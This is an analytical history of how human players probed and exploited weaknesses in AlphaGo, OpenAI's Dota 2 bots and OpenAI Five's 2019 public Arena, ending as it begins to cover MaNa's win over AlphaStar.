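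The next version to play in public, AlphaGo Master, began playing professionals on 29 December 2016 under the name Magister on Tygem, an online Go server. It soon changed its name to Master and moved to another server, FoxGo. On 4 January 2017 Google DeepMind confirmed that the player was an updated AlphaGo. It finished with 60 wins and no losses, including three wins over Ke Jie.

Many of Master's opponents were world champions, and Gu Li offered 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) to the first person to beat the program. Many people quickly suspected that Master was a computer because it played ten games a day with little or no rest.

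The streak is good evidence that DeepMind had reduced the problem. If delusions had still occurred in one game in five, and Master had lost each of those games, its chance of winning 60 in a row would have been about 1 in 650,000. But its opponents may have failed to exploit some delusions. All but one of the games were fast, with 20 or 30 seconds per move in overtime, and Lee had needed far longer than that to find the wedge.

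Ke Jie had more time when he played Master in Wuzhen, China, in May 2017, but he lost all three games. Master also beat a team of five professionals there. They chose their moves together, which gave the human side several chances to notice a mistake. DeepMind then retired AlphaGo from competition.

In October 2017 Google DeepMind published the results of AlphaGo Zero. The program beat the version that played Lee by 100 games to none after three days of training, and beat Master by 89 games to 11 after 40 days.

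These scores show how much stronger the programs had become, and greater strength probably made the old delusions less common. But the 100 wins came against one earlier program with known weaknesses. AlphaGo Zero also lost 11 games to Master, and the score alone doesn't show whether those losses came from serious misjudgements or from ordinary close games.

### What outsiders could not test

DeepMind never let the public play AlphaGo, and even Lee and Ke Jie had only a few games each. Nobody outside the company could play hundreds of games against a frozen copy and return to any position that looked promising.

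One member of Solomon and Kirby's forum guessed that if Lee repeated his moves from the fourth game, AlphaGo would probably repeat its own and lose again. Players could have tested this on a frozen copy of the program. They could also have set up the position after the wedge, run AlphaGo's search many times and counted how often it chose K10. Moving a few surrounding stones would have shown whether it had trouble with only this position or with a class of fights.

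DeepMind did publish a lot of material for players to study. In September 2016 it released detailed commentaries by Fan Hui, Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang on the Lee match, including AlphaGo's assessments during play (American Go E-Journal, *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After "Exhaustive Analysis"*, 2016). After the Wuzhen event it released 50 games AlphaGo had played against itself. In December 2017 it added a teaching tool with Master's estimates for about 6,000 openings, each based on ten million simulations.

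The teaching tool came closest to letting outsiders test AlphaGo, but it covered only openings that DeepMind had chosen. Lee played his wedge in a middle-game fight. A player who suspected a weakness in that kind of position could not enter the position and see how AlphaGo would reply.

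## OpenAI's first Dota 2 bots and the players who beat them, 2017 to 2018

OpenAI let outsiders look for weaknesses in its Dota 2 programs from early on, while DeepMind gave them few chances to do so with AlphaGo. In August 2017 OpenAI's first bot, which played one against one, beat several of the world's best players and then lost to ordinary visitors at the same tournament. A year later OpenAI Five, which played five against five, lost to two teams of professionals.

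### How Dota 2 works

In Dota 2, two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a square map. Each player controls one hero, a character with its own abilities. A team wins by destroying the Ancient, a building inside the enemy base. Three paths, called lanes, connect the bases, and towers along each lane shoot at attackers. Both bases keep sending out creeps, weak computer-controlled soldiers that march down the lanes and attack any enemies they meet.

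Heroes start at level 1 and become much stronger during a game. They gain experience and gold by killing creeps and enemy heroes. Experience raises a hero's level, and gold buys items that heal the hero, speed it up or strengthen its attacks. A courier, a unit that cannot fight, carries items from the shop to the heroes.

Players see only the areas near their own units and buildings. They can place wards to reveal part of the map, but some heroes and items provide invisibility. This hides a hero even at close range unless the other team can detect it.

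In the one-on-one version, two players fight over a single lane, and the winner is the first to kill the opponent twice or destroy a tower. In OpenAI's games, both sides played the same hero, Shadow Fiend. Its main spell, the raze, is an explosion on the ground. MCV's *OpenAI Dota 2 bot beats Dendi in showmatch at The International* describes the spell as powerful but hard to aim.

### The bot's week at The International 2017

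The one-on-one bot improved quickly. In May 2017 a tester with an MMR (matchmaking rating, the game's measure of skill) of 1,500 said he was getting better faster than the bot was. Only 15% of players rank below that level. On 8 July the bot won its first game against a semi-professional rated 7,500, higher than 99.99% of players. In August OpenAI took it to The International in Seattle, where it played these professionals:

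| Date | Opponent | Bot's wins–losses |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Blitz | 3–0 |
| 7 August | Pajkatt | 2–1 |
| 7 August | CC&C | 3–0 |
| 9 August | Arteezy | 10–0 |
| 10 August | SumaiL | 6–0 |
| 11 August | Dendi | 2–0 |

Dendi, a former world champion, played the bot on the main stage. He lost the first game in under ten minutes and gave up the second after a few minutes, according to Synced (2018).

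OpenAI kept training the bot between matches, so the players did not all face the same version. SumaiL, one of the best one-on-one players in the world, called the 10 August version unbeatable. He then played the previous day's version and apparently won 2–1. On the day of the Dendi match, OpenAI's post *Dota 2* called the bot "undefeated against many top professionals". OpenAI's longer account five days later included the bot's loss to Pajkatt.

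### Pajkatt's magic wand

Pajkatt won his game by buying a magic wand unusually early. A wand gains charges when enemies cast spells nearby, and its owner can spend them to recover health instantly. Pajkatt lured the bot into a fight, then healed himself with the wand and another cheap item. According to OpenAI, the bot was usually very good at judging who would win a fight, but it had never played against an early wand. It attacked an opponent who could survive more damage than it had learned to expect.

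The gap existed because the bot did not choose its own items. OpenAI's developers had written a few dozen item builds, which are lists of what to buy and in what order, and both copies of the bot in a self-play game used builds from this set. None included an early wand, so self-play could not have prepared the bot for one.

In response, OpenAI added Pajkatt's build to the set and trained the bot further. On Thursday, SumaiL noticed that the bot had learned to cast razes while out of its opponent's sight. A spell cast out of sight does not charge the opponent's wand, a rule the developers hadn't known. The bot had probably learned to do this because its training opponents now carried wands.

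Self-play removed another weakness without human help. On Wednesday the newest version was losing a lot of health at the start of each game. The developers considered going back to an older version, then realised that the new bot was baiting other copies of itself into attacking. With further training, the copies learned to counter the bait. OpenAI could not wait for that training to finish, so it used Monday's bot for the opening and the new bot for the rest of the game. The combined bot was ready twenty minutes before Arteezy arrived.

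Pajkatt's single win does not prove that his item build exploited a weakness in the bot, because he was a strong professional and OpenAI changed the bot before anyone else could try the same build. But the cause of the bot's loss is much clearer than the cause of AlphaGo's loss to Lee, and visitors soon found another item build that worked.

### A thousand games against the bot

After the Dendi match, visitors played over 1,000 games against the bot and could use any method they liked. Valve, which makes Dota 2, offered 50 cosmetic outfits for Shadow Fiend as prizes for beating it, and htxt.co.za (2017) reported that people had won them all by the end of the night. Dot Esports noted that the winners were not professionals.

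Fifty wins in 1,000 games would be a 5% success rate, but the real rate may have been different because people could keep winning after the prizes ran out. These visitors had far more attempts than the professionals and could learn from one another's failures. OpenAI grouped their successful methods into three types.

In **creep pulling**, the player walked past the bot's front towers to where its creeps appeared and got them to give chase. The player repeated this with each new group until dozens of creeps were following them around the map. Without these creeps to defend the lane, the bot's tower gradually fell. One prizewinner quoted by htxt.co.za said the general strategy was to win by taking the first tower.

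This is the clearest exploit of the three, because the player does not have to outfight the bot. The bot would rarely have met it in self-play, because a copy that wandered behind the enemy towers would lose gold and experience immediately, and would benefit only if it kept pulling creeps until a tower fell. A human opponent would probably recognise the trick and stop it, even without having seen it before.

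**Orb of Venom with Wind Lace.** Orb of Venom slows enemies the hero hits, and Wind Lace makes the hero faster. A player who bought both at the start could chase down the bot and kill it at level 1, but then had to use that lead to get a second kill. This method takes more skill than creep pulling, but like Pajkatt's win, it gains its advantage from an unusual purchase. This suggests that adding the wand build had fixed the bot's response to one item without preparing it for unusual items in general.

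**Razes at level 1.** Several players rated between 6,000 and 7,000 killed the bot at level 1 by hitting it with three to five razes in quick succession. The bot had faced razes throughout self-play, because both copies used them. Landing so many in a row takes accurate aim, and these players were among the top 1%, though still rated well below Arteezy, who lost all ten of his games. The burst fails if one or two razes miss, but even a tactic that usually fails will sometimes succeed in a thousand games. A very skilled player could beat the bot this way, but these wins are weaker evidence of a gap in its training.

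Some ideas did not work at all. SirActionSlacks, a Dota personality, tried to distract the bot by rushing it with couriers, and failed.

OpenAI expected that it could fix all three problems in the one-on-one game the way it had fixed the wand. Adding each discovery to the training would be less practical in the five-on-five game, which has many more possible situations, so the next program would have to handle ones that nobody had listed in advance.

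### OpenAI Five

OpenAI introduced OpenAI Five in June 2018. The five copies of its network had identical parameters, but each kept its own memory of the game and received a signal identifying the hero it controlled. The copies had no separate channel for messages. To encourage teamwork, OpenAI gradually shifted the reward during training from each hero's own results to the team's average (OpenAI, 2018).

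OpenAI gradually loosened its restrictions on the game. At an internal event in June, both teams played the same five heroes, and neither could use invisibility. By August the hero pool had grown to 18. The developers still used hand-written rules for some decisions, including what to buy and how to move the courier. In matches each hero bought its main items in a fixed order, so OpenAI Five could not adapt its purchases to an unusual opponent, as a human player would.

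OpenAI Five played a fifth of its training games against past versions, and Berner and colleagues explain how the system selected them. Each version i had a score q, and the system picked it with a probability p proportional to e^q. If the current version beat it, its score changed as follows:

q → q − 0.01 / (N · p)

N is the number of past versions. If the past version won, its score stayed the same. Because of the division by p, rarely picked versions lost more points per defeat. Over many games, each version's score therefore fell at a rate that depended only on how often the current version beat that opponent. Old versions that could still beat the current one kept their scores and appeared more often.

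This gave OpenAI Five more practice against the old strategies that still caused it trouble, but could not add strategies that no version had used.

### How randomised training was meant to close the gaps

OpenAI also changed the conditions of the training games. It had first done this in 2017, after an early one-on-one agent beat scripted bots but played badly against humans. The developers randomly varied the heroes' health, speed and starting level, and the agent began to beat people. When a tester later found a way to beat the one-on-one bot consistently, OpenAI increased the randomisation and he started to lose. This is better evidence than the wand fix, because the developers did not have to add his method to the training.

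For OpenAI Five they randomised several more things:

- **Heroes.** The system drew both teams at random from the pool, which prepared the program for combinations that it would not have picked itself.
- **Items.** It added, removed or swapped items in the standard builds. It chose the additions according to how often people bought them for that hero, the only part of the training that used data from human games.
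- **Lanes.** It assigned each hero to one or more lanes and penalised it for leaving them. The developers did this because all five heroes tended to stay together in one lane, which won fights but gave up the gold available elsewhere.

Random items were the most direct response to Pajkatt's wand, because the copies could now face item combinations that no developer had thought of. But the developers acknowledged that a team with random items would probably play worse than one with a carefully designed build. The program would then face many opponents with unusual items but few who had planned their whole game around them.

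Randomising training games varies the starting conditions more easily than the opponent's plan. OpenAI was already varying movement speed before The International 2017, but the bot lost to players who used Orb of Venom and Wind Lace to outrun it. Creep pulling is even harder to produce through randomisation because it depends on what the player does over several minutes.

### The benchmark match in August 2018

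On 5 August 2018 OpenAI Five played three games in San Francisco against Blitz, Cap, Fogged, Merlini and MoonMeander. Four of the five had played professionally, and as a group they ranked above 99.95% of players. OpenAI Five won the first two games in under 25 minutes each.

The players began to find weaknesses in the second game, according to PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros*. The bots placed wards in awkward spots and did little to stop heroes who used invisibility to escape. At one point the human team blocked a bot's path with Fissure, a spell that creates a temporary wall, and the bot stood still instead of looking for a way out. Berner and colleagues confirm that OpenAI Five had trouble with the geometry of this spell, even when its own hero was casting it. The human team could not use these weaknesses to win the game.

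For the third game, OpenAI let the audience pick the bots' heroes, and the audience deliberately chose a bad combination. OpenAI (2018) reported that the network's estimate of its chance of winning was 2.9% before the game began. The estimate rose to 17% at one point, but the humans won after 35 minutes and 47 seconds.

This loss is weak evidence about whether an opponent could exploit OpenAI Five. Under normal rules each team picks its own heroes, and OpenAI Five used the same estimates to avoid combinations like this one. The 2.9% figure also came from a network trained on self-play, so it estimated those heroes' chances if both sides played like OpenAI Five. A human team might have valued them differently. Before the first game, the network had estimated OpenAI Five's chance of winning at 95% with a selection that human observers considered roughly even.

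### The losses to professional teams

Four days later OpenAI Five played a private match against Team Secret, one of the best teams in the world. It won the first game in 17 minutes and lost the next two. In a message quoted in The Register's *OpenAI bots smashed in their first clash against human Dota 2 pros*, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, said Team Secret had spent the first game adjusting to the bots' style. He also said OpenAI Five had lost to several non-professional teams in the week before The International. Those teams could have found an exploit, but he did not say how they won.

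At The International in Vancouver, OpenAI Five lost to the Brazilian team paiN Gaming on 22 August. The next day it lost to five Chinese veterans, whom The Wire names as xiao8, BurNIng, rOtK, Ferrari_430 and SanSheng. The lengths of the August games, as listed by Berner and colleagues, show a clear pattern:

| Opponent | Games won | Games lost |
|---|---|---|
| Blitz's team | 21:38, 24:56 | 35:47 |
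| Team Secret | 17:00 | 48:46, 38:55 |
| paiN Gaming | none | 52:29 |
| Chinese veterans | none | 45:44 |

OpenAI Five won only short games. Berner and colleagues say that early in training it concentrated on large group fights and spent less effort gathering resources for later. It won quickly if these fights went well, but had no good way to recover if it fell behind. An opponent could therefore do well by avoiding early fights and surviving. The table doesn't prove this caused the losses, since stronger teams would survive longer against any style of play.

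The game against paiN fits this explanation. The bots took the lead in gold about a third of the way through and killed more heroes than paiN did. But paiN kept destroying towers, won the final fight and destroyed the Ancient. The Register reported that the bots hesitated outside the lair of Roshan, a powerful monster that gives a valuable reward to the team that kills it, and this left the map open to paiN. They also cast strong spells when few or no enemies were nearby. Mike Cook, a games researcher quoted in TechRadar's *Pro gamers defeat Elon Musk's AI bots in Dota 2* (2018), judged them very good from moment to moment but bad at larger decisions.

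The Wire reported that in Vancouver the bots tended to stay together even when they needed to spread out, and that the human teams attacked the openings this left. OpenAI's account of the Chinese game describes back-and-forth fights but doesn't identify a winning tactic.

### How OpenAI explained the defeats

Some observers blamed the bots' losses in Vancouver on a change to the courier rules. Until a few days before the tournament, each hero had its own courier, which enemies could not kill. These couriers brought a steady supply of healing items, so the bots could keep attacking when human heroes would have had to retreat. At the tournament, each team had only one courier, which enemies could kill. According to The Wire, the bots still played as if their items would always arrive.

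OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) confirms that the program had trained with a single courier for only six days, but rejects this as the cause of the losses. The games against Team Secret support OpenAI's view. OpenAI Five lost two of those three games even though it had the extra couriers and had picked its own heroes, whereas a third party picked them in Vancouver. The new rule may still have made the bots weaker.

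Susan Zhang, an engineer on the project, pointed to the program's limited time horizon. OpenAI Five gave less weight to later rewards, on a scale of about 14 minutes, so a reward 14 minutes away counted for about 37% of an immediate one, and a reward 30 minutes away for about 12%. This could make it undervalue preparation for the end of a long game, although it also received rewards along the way for things like gold and towers.

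OpenAI concluded that the program needed more training, fewer bugs and less hand-written logic. Brockman had not expected to win. According to PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players at The International* (2018), he said the system typically lost to a new opponent at first and won after it had learned how to play against it.

OpenAI Five improved with more training. In October it won all three private games against Team Lithium, another professional team. Two of these games used the hero selections from Vancouver and lasted over 48 minutes, so the program could now win long games with heroes it had not picked. According to OpenAI, the version that beat OG in April 2019 won 99.9% of its games against the version that lost in Vancouver.

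## The public test of OpenAI Five in April 2019

OpenAI Five played Team OG in San Francisco on 13 April 2019, eight months after it lost to two teams at The International in Vancouver. OG had won that tournament. OpenAI Five comfortably won both games of the best-of-three match, according to The Register's *OpenAI retires its Dota-2 playing bots after crushing e-sport pros* (2019).

OpenAI engineer Susan Zhang said in a Reddit question-and-answer thread that, during the first game, the program estimated its chance of winning at 95% when most of the developers still thought the game was even. Shortly afterwards, the program won a large fight and advanced on OG's base.

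OG did better in the hero selection for the second game. Before play began, OpenAI Five estimated its chance of winning at about 60%, compared with 70% in the first game, according to notes that the writer gwern posted on a reinforcement learning forum. But WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity* reports that OpenAI Five began destroying OG's barracks after only 17 minutes. Barracks are buildings inside the base, and a team that loses them faces stronger enemy creeps for the rest of the game. OG gave up soon after.

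The match did not settle whether OpenAI had fixed the weakness of 2018, when the program won short games and lost long ones. gwern pointed out that OG never put the program far enough behind to show whether it still played badly when losing. Another forum member thought that professionals had little reason to practise a version of Dota with only 17 heroes, since their tournaments used the full game.

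In an interview quoted by the machine-learning researcher Alex Irpan, OG's Johan Sundstein, who plays as N0tail, said his team would surely win at least one game out of five and would win very reliably if it could play 50. Sundstein thought the program had exploitable flaws in how it dealt with vision, meaning which parts of the map each team can see.

### What OpenAI wanted to find out

Berner and colleagues also argue that winning a showmatch, in this case two games against one team, demonstrates great skill but doesn't prove that a program can handle the full variety of things people might try. OpenAI therefore opened OpenAI Five to the public, in an event called the Arena, to learn whether "creative or out-of-distribution play" could beat it consistently. When OpenAI announced the event, it acknowledged that clever strategies had worked against its one-on-one bot in 2017 and said it did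 not know how well such strategies would work against OpenAI Five.

Irpan expected someone to find a "cheese", gaming slang for a crude plan that wins because the opponent can't handle it. AlphaGo Master had won 60 games out of 60, but far more than 60 people would try to beat OpenAI Five, and he thought the number of attempts would matter more than the players' skill. gwern wrote in advance that if players around the world worked together and still could not force the program into a long game or find a cheese, it would be safe to conclude that it was very good.

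### How the Arena worked

The Arena was open for 78 hours, from 6 p.m. Pacific time on Thursday 18 April until just before midnight on Sunday 21 April. Anyone with an account on Steam, the online service that distributes Dota 2, could register. Players could compete against five bots or join a mixed team of humans and bots in a cooperative mode.

Both sides chose from the same 17 heroes, which allow 6,188 different teams of five. Irpan calculated that there were about 9.8 million possible match-ups, few enough for a computer to evaluate them all during hero selection and pick the hero that leaves the opponent the fewest good responses. A human team was therefore unlikely to win with a hero combination that the program had not evaluated, although the program's evaluation could still be wrong.

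OpenAI Five played the Arena games with a frozen policy. In nadipity's thread, David Farhi, another developer, explained that OpenAI had exported a copy of the network a few days earlier. The original continued to train against itself, but the developers did not want to risk technical problems by updating the copy for a tiny improvement. Farhi added that training on the Arena games would have made almost no difference, because all the games so far contained less data than about one minute of self-play.

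### The results

Berner and colleagues report that 3,193 teams played 7,257 competitive games against OpenAI Five, which won 7,215 and lost 42. Twenty-nine teams, about 0.9%, beat it at least once.

OpenAI Five's usually quoted win rate of 99.4% depends on how one treats games that the humans abandoned. They left 3,140 games before the end, some straight after hero selection.

| Treatment of abandoned games | Wins | Losses | Win rate |
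|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as wins for OpenAI Five | 7,215 | 42 | 99.4% |
| Leave them out | 4,075 | 42 | 99.0% |

Counting abandoned games as wins is reasonable because people often leave when they are losing and OpenAI Five never leaves. Berner and colleagues accept that a few teams probably left for technical or personal reasons. But a team that quits after hero selection has not tested the program's play. The 4,117 games that both sides completed are a better count of serious attempts to beat it. OpenAI Five lost one in 98 of those games, compared with one in 173 when abandoned games are counted as wins.

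Several news reports mixed up the numbers. WIN.gg wrote that 42 human teams had won, but 42 is the number of games that human teams won. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) gave 99.4% as the share of challengers that the program defeated, but it is the share of games that the program won. GamesBeat paired the smaller count of 4,075 wins with the win rate for the larger count.

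The reports of repeated wins are also slightly inconsistent. If 29 teams shared 42 wins, only 13 of those wins can have gone to teams that had already won. One team won ten games, which accounts for nine of the 13. That leaves four, but Engadget says that three other teams each won three games in a row, which would require six. The sources may have counted teams differently, perhaps because players moved between teams. GamesBeat counts 115 winning players, enough for only 23 full teams, so some people probably won with more than one team. However the teams are counted, the one with ten wins was responsible for almost a quarter of OpenAI Five's losses.

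### Who won

Nobody beat OpenAI Five for the first six hours and nine minutes, and GamesBeat reports that the first human win took 459 games. Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, won that game in 45 minutes with 34 kills to the bots' 24. ONE Esports, which gives these details, also mentions allegations of cheating but doesn't explain them. The game's length fits the pattern of August 2018, when every game OpenAI Five lost lasted more than 35 minutes.

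The 115 winners had an average MMR of 6,500, and 63% of them held Immortal, the highest rank in the game. They made up less than 1% of the 15,019 people WIN.gg counted in the competitive mode. Thousands of ordinary teams tried and failed, so Irpan was only partly right to expect the number of attempts to matter more than skill.

The winners also seem to have been persistent. According to GamesBeat, teams with at least one win won 24% of their games. If that figure pools all their games, they played about 175, or six per team, while the average team in the Arena played just over two. Persistence may not have caused the wins, because a team that had won once had more reason to keep playing.

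### How one team won ten games

ONE Esports describes how one team won ten games in a row, but doesn't name the team. The players split up and attacked towers in separate lanes, which Dota players call split-pushing. OpenAI Five tended to move its heroes as a group, which left the other two lanes open. If the whole group came to defend a tower, the humans there could leave while their teammates attacked somewhere else.

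They also avoided team fights, where the bots were most dangerous because all five reacted together and could aim their spells at the same target. A lost fight would have given the bots gold and experience for every kill, and time to destroy buildings while the humans' dead heroes waited to come back to life.

A team that never fights would normally lose its base, since it has to let the enemy walk up to the buildings. The players prevented this by cutting creeps, or killing the enemy's creeps before they arrive. Dota 2 gives buildings backdoor protection, a rule that makes them much harder to damage when no enemy creeps are nearby. Without creeps, the five bots could attack a building for a long time and achieve little. The creep-pulling trick of 2017 also took away the bot's creeps, although its purpose was to leave the bot's own tower undefended.

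A hero who attacks a building alone is an easy target for an ambush. The players therefore relied on invisibility to make short attacks on buildings and to escape. A good human team would use items that reveal invisible heroes, but OpenAI Five had not properly learned to deal with invisibility.

The team's last step was to attack the Ancient as soon as it was exposed, using items they had bought to do extra damage to buildings. Players can damage the Ancient only after they have destroyed the towers that guard it. The bots were too slow to defend it. In self-play, a team that reaches the enemy's Ancient has usually just won a big fight, so the network probably had little practice against a few heroes attacking the Ancient while the defending team was alive but elsewhere.

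Together these steps turned the game into a race to destroy buildings. OpenAI Five would probably have won most fights, but the humans mostly avoided them.

The rules of the Arena made this plan harder than it would have been in the full game. A member of gwern's forum had called split-pushing the typical answer to the bots' early group attacks, but said the mobile heroes who are good at it were missing from the pool of 17. OpenAI had also removed items that let a player control several units at once, which helps in attacking a lane from a distance. With all 117 heroes, the humans would have had better tools, but OpenAI Five would also have trained against those tools, so it is hard to say which side would have gained more.

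### Luck, skill or an exploit

Luck can't explain ten wins in a row. On average, the teams in the Arena won about one completed game in a hundred. If all 3,193 teams had had an even chance in every game, each would have had a 1 in 1,024 chance of winning any given ten games, and a few such streaks would have been unremarkable. But for a team that won 24% of its games, the rate GamesBeat gives for the winners, the chance is about 1 in 1.6 million. Even with 29 such teams, a streak would happen about once in 54,000 weekends like this one.

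Skill is harder to rule out, because the players may have been among the best in the world. But OpenAI Five had just beaten the world champions twice, and it had won private matches against three other professional teams, Team Lithium, Alliance and SG e-sports, without losing a game. A team that could beat it consistently at ordinary Dota would not have needed to avoid fighting it. The players probably won mainly because of their plan, so this was very likely an exploit. We could be certain if a weaker team had copied the plan and won, but ONE Esports doesn't report such a case.

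The streak also allows a rough estimate of OpenAI Five's exploitability. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, the value of the game is 0 when averaged over the two sides of the map. The human teams together averaged about −0.99 a game. If the ten games are a fair sample of what the plan could do, the team's true win rate was above 74% with 95% confidence, for an average score of at least 0.48. A best response would do at least as well, so the program's exploitability would be at least 0.48 out of a maximum of 1.

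This calculation overstates how well the plan worked, because it counts only the best streak of the weekend and ignores any games the team lost while developing its method. But the estimate would have to be far too high for the plan's true result to be close to the average of −0.99. OpenAI Five did extremely well against the teams that happened to play it, but badly against one team that had worked out how to play against it.

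### What the bots could not observe

Some of OpenAI Five's weaknesses came from missing information. It received game data through an interface that Valve provides for bots, rather than from the screen, and OpenAI's code passed part of that data to the network. The network received every visible event at once, which was an advantage over humans, who see only a section of the map in detail at any moment. But it had no access to anything that the interface or the code left out.

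One of the gaps involved Shrapnel, a spell that damages enemies inside an area on the ground. The Reddit user RogueCarpet explained in nadipity's thread that the bots could not see where the area was. They walked into it, started to lose health and walked out again. They had a similar problem with Fissure, whose wall they discovered only when they tried to move and their route changed unexpectedly. This probably explains why a bot stood still behind a Fissure in the August 2018 match.

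Zhang agreed with RogueCarpet and said that in any engineering project, the developers will forget to include some observations. As another example, nadipity said the team took a long time to realise that their own code was preventing the bots from seeing and attacking a missile that one of the heroes fires. Berner and colleagues list better observations of area effects among the changes made in January 2019, but the problem with Shrapnel remained in April.

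More training cannot supply information that the network never receives. It can at most teach the bots to react sooner to indirect signs, such as a sudden loss of health.

### What OpenAI had scripted

OpenAI Five still used hand-written rules to buy items and move the courier, and another script moved items in and out of a hero's backpack. Brockman wrote in a tweet quoted by ONE Esports that "scripted components are a clear weakness that won't change with training". When the ten-win team bought items for attacking buildings, the bots could not change their own purchases in response.

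The rules even distorted what the network learned. Players had noticed that the bots sometimes placed four wards in the same spot, which reveals no more of the map than one ward does. nadipity explained that a script decided when to buy wards. Zhang's theory was that the network had learned to drop them wherever the bots stood, to make room for more valuable items rather than to see more of the map.

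OpenAI had tried to replace some of these rules. Zhang said the network learned to manage its backpack about as well as the script did. The developers removed this ability before the OG match because training had become unstable and they suspected recent additions were the cause. Przemysław Dębiak, a developer who posted as FakePsyho, said early experiments in letting the network choose its own items were promising, but the team ran out of time to use this approach.

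### What the network had not learned

Brockman distinguished invisibility from the scripts as something the program could still learn. Dębiak said warding had turned out much harder for the bots than he expected, and he was fairly sure that they had been better at it in August 2018.

Invisibility does not fit neatly into Brockman's distinction. Players usually reveal invisible heroes with consumable items, and a script decided when the bots bought these. The network could not learn when to use such an item if the script had not bought one. Dębiak said that the developers themselves often could not tell whether a skill was too hard for the network or a mistake of theirs had kept the network from learning it.

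If a copy had learned during self-play to beat others by using invisibility, further training should have taught those others a defence. This did not happen, probably because the benefit comes only at the end of a long sequence. A hero has to get the right item, reach an undefended lane, damage a building, escape, and repeat this until the damage wins the game. A copy that tried only one or two of these steps would gain little and would lose the gold it could have earned elsewhere.

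OpenAI tried to make some rare skills easier to discover. For example, Zhang said the developers randomly varied the health of the monster Roshan in training, so the bots sometimes met a version weak enough to kill and learned that killing it was worthwhile. When a player suggested special practice for warding and invisibility, Zhang replied that the developers had tried several such methods but the problems remained.

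Self-play also gave the network inaccurate estimates of how well its group attacks worked. Dębiak thought it greatly underestimated them against humans, because it had learned their value against copies of itself that defended with the same excellent coordination. The ten-win team exploited the opposite error. The bots kept making group attacks even though these achieved much less against opponents who cut creeps and refused to fight than against another copy.

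The bots' weakness against split-pushing may have come partly from planning only a short time ahead. Jonathan Raiman, another developer, said the team had looked for signs of long-term planning in the network and found that it committed to particular towers and objectives 60 to 90 seconds in advance. Split-pushing works over a much longer period. Each tower lost in an empty lane does the bots little immediate harm, and the danger becomes obvious only when the way to the Ancient is open.

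### How players pooled their discoveries

Players compared notes throughout the weekend. ONE Esports mentions Reddit threads and Discord chat servers dedicated to beating OpenAI Five. Packt Hub quotes one player who wrote that "the bots are locked, they are not learning, but we humans are". Packt Hub itself claimed that the program learned from every game, but Farhi's account of the frozen copy shows that the player was right.

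The developers also helped players, perhaps without meaning to. Their Reddit thread was online while the Arena was still open, so readers could learn that the bots did not see Shrapnel and did not choose their own items. Players could also watch other teams' attempts on the streaming service Twitch, where 486,000 people saw Arena games, according to GamesBeat.

But the number of winning teams grew only slightly faster as this knowledge spread. WIN.gg reports that three teams had won by the end of the first 1,000 games. If the 29 winning teams had got their first wins at an even rate over the weekend, about four would have won by then. Many teams may never have read the discussions. Others may have known what to do but been unable to do it, since the ten-win plan requires five people to attack in different places, keep track of the bots and escape in time.

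Most people also had little time to practise. GamesBeat reported an average of two and a half hours per player, enough for about three full games, although one person played for almost 30 of the 78 hours. Sundstein had thought even the world champions would need about 50 games to win very reliably.

### Brockman's claim that nobody found an easy exploit

After the Arena closed, Brockman told GamesBeat that the community had catalogued every weakness but nobody had found "the kinds of easy-to-execute exploits that human-programmed game bots suffer from". The results support this claim as he worded it. The one-on-one bot of 2017 had lost to creep pulling, which let visitors win without outfighting it. In 2019 people won 42 of 7,257 games against OpenAI Five, and nearly all of those wins required great skill and a well-organised team. Timbers and colleagues proposed measuring robustness by how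 hard an exploit is to learn. By that measure, OpenAI Five was much more robust than its predecessor.

But Berner and colleagues had asked whether creative play could beat the program consistently, and one team showed that it could. The team found a reliable method within 78 hours, using a restricted set of heroes and without access to the network. A method that is hard to carry out still exposes a serious weakness if a skilled opponent can repeat it as often as they like.

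Brockman also answered critics who took the losses as proof that OpenAI Five could not adapt. Packt Hub quotes him contrasting its complete defeat by professionals in 2018 with a loss rate of 0.7% against "the entire Internet". This is a fair reply to anyone who thought the program was weak, but the loss rate was low mostly because it faced teams without a working plan. The critics were right that a frozen policy could not adapt when a team found a plan that worked.

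Brockman went further and said the result gave OpenAI more confidence that it could make future systems robust and hard to subvert in the real world. The Arena is weak evidence for that, because most challengers played for a few hours for fun and the program was available for only one long weekend. Someone with a strong reason to defeat a deployed system could spend months on it and would need only one method that worked.

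OpenAI turned the program off on 22 April, the day after the Arena closed. It soon trained a stronger agent called Rerun but never reopened the Arena, so the team that had won ten games could not test its plan against the new agent.

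## MaNa's win over AlphaStar, January 2019

On 24 January 2019, the professional StarCraft II player Grzegorz Komincz, who plays as MaNa, beat AlphaStar in a game that DeepMind streamed live. He had lost all five of his previous games against it. He won by flying a few units into AlphaStar's base several times during the game. Each time, AlphaStar brought its whole army back to deal with them.

### How StarCraft II works

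Each player chooses one of three races, which have different workers, buildings and armies. In The Escapist's *AI Hasn't Really Mastered StarCraft II*, the game developer Shamus Young describes the Zerg as relying on large numbers of cheap units, the Protoss as relying on a few expensive and durable ones, and the Terrans as falling in between. Most professionals specialise in one race.

Workers gather the resources that pay for everything else. In a second article for The Escapist, Young gives a simplified example in which a worker and a soldier each cost 50, and a worker brings in 40 a minute. The worker pays for itself in 75 seconds, and its later income can buy more workers. A player who builds soldiers too early therefore falls behind, but one who builds only workers can lose to a small attack.

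The right balance depends on what the opponent is building, which a player can see only with units or buildings nearby. Players send units to scout, and they hide their own buildings to mislead the opponent.

Players call managing the economy "macro" and controlling individual units "micro". Good micro can decide a battle between equal armies. A player who pulls each damaged unit back just before it dies keeps it fighting while the opponent's units die one by one.

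Harassment means raiding with a few units to kill workers or distract the opponent rather than to win the game. One common form is the drop, in which a flying transport unloads units inside the enemy base. The transport can cross cliffs that ground units have to walk around, so it can leave before a defending army catches it.

Five Protoss units matter here:

| Unit | What it does |
|---|---|
| Warp prism | Flies and carries other units |
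| Immortal | Slow, expensive ground unit that is very strong against stalkers |
| Stalker | Mobile, basic ground unit that can shoot at both ground and air |
| Phoenix | Fast flying unit that is good at killing other flying units |
| Oracle | Flying unit that raids workers but can't shoot at other flying units |

### Ten games against ten agents

DeepMind first tested AlphaStar in private. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) reports that AlphaStar beat Dario Wünsch, who plays as TLO, five games to none on 12 December 2018, and beat MaNa by the same score a week later. DeepMind announced both results during the January broadcast.

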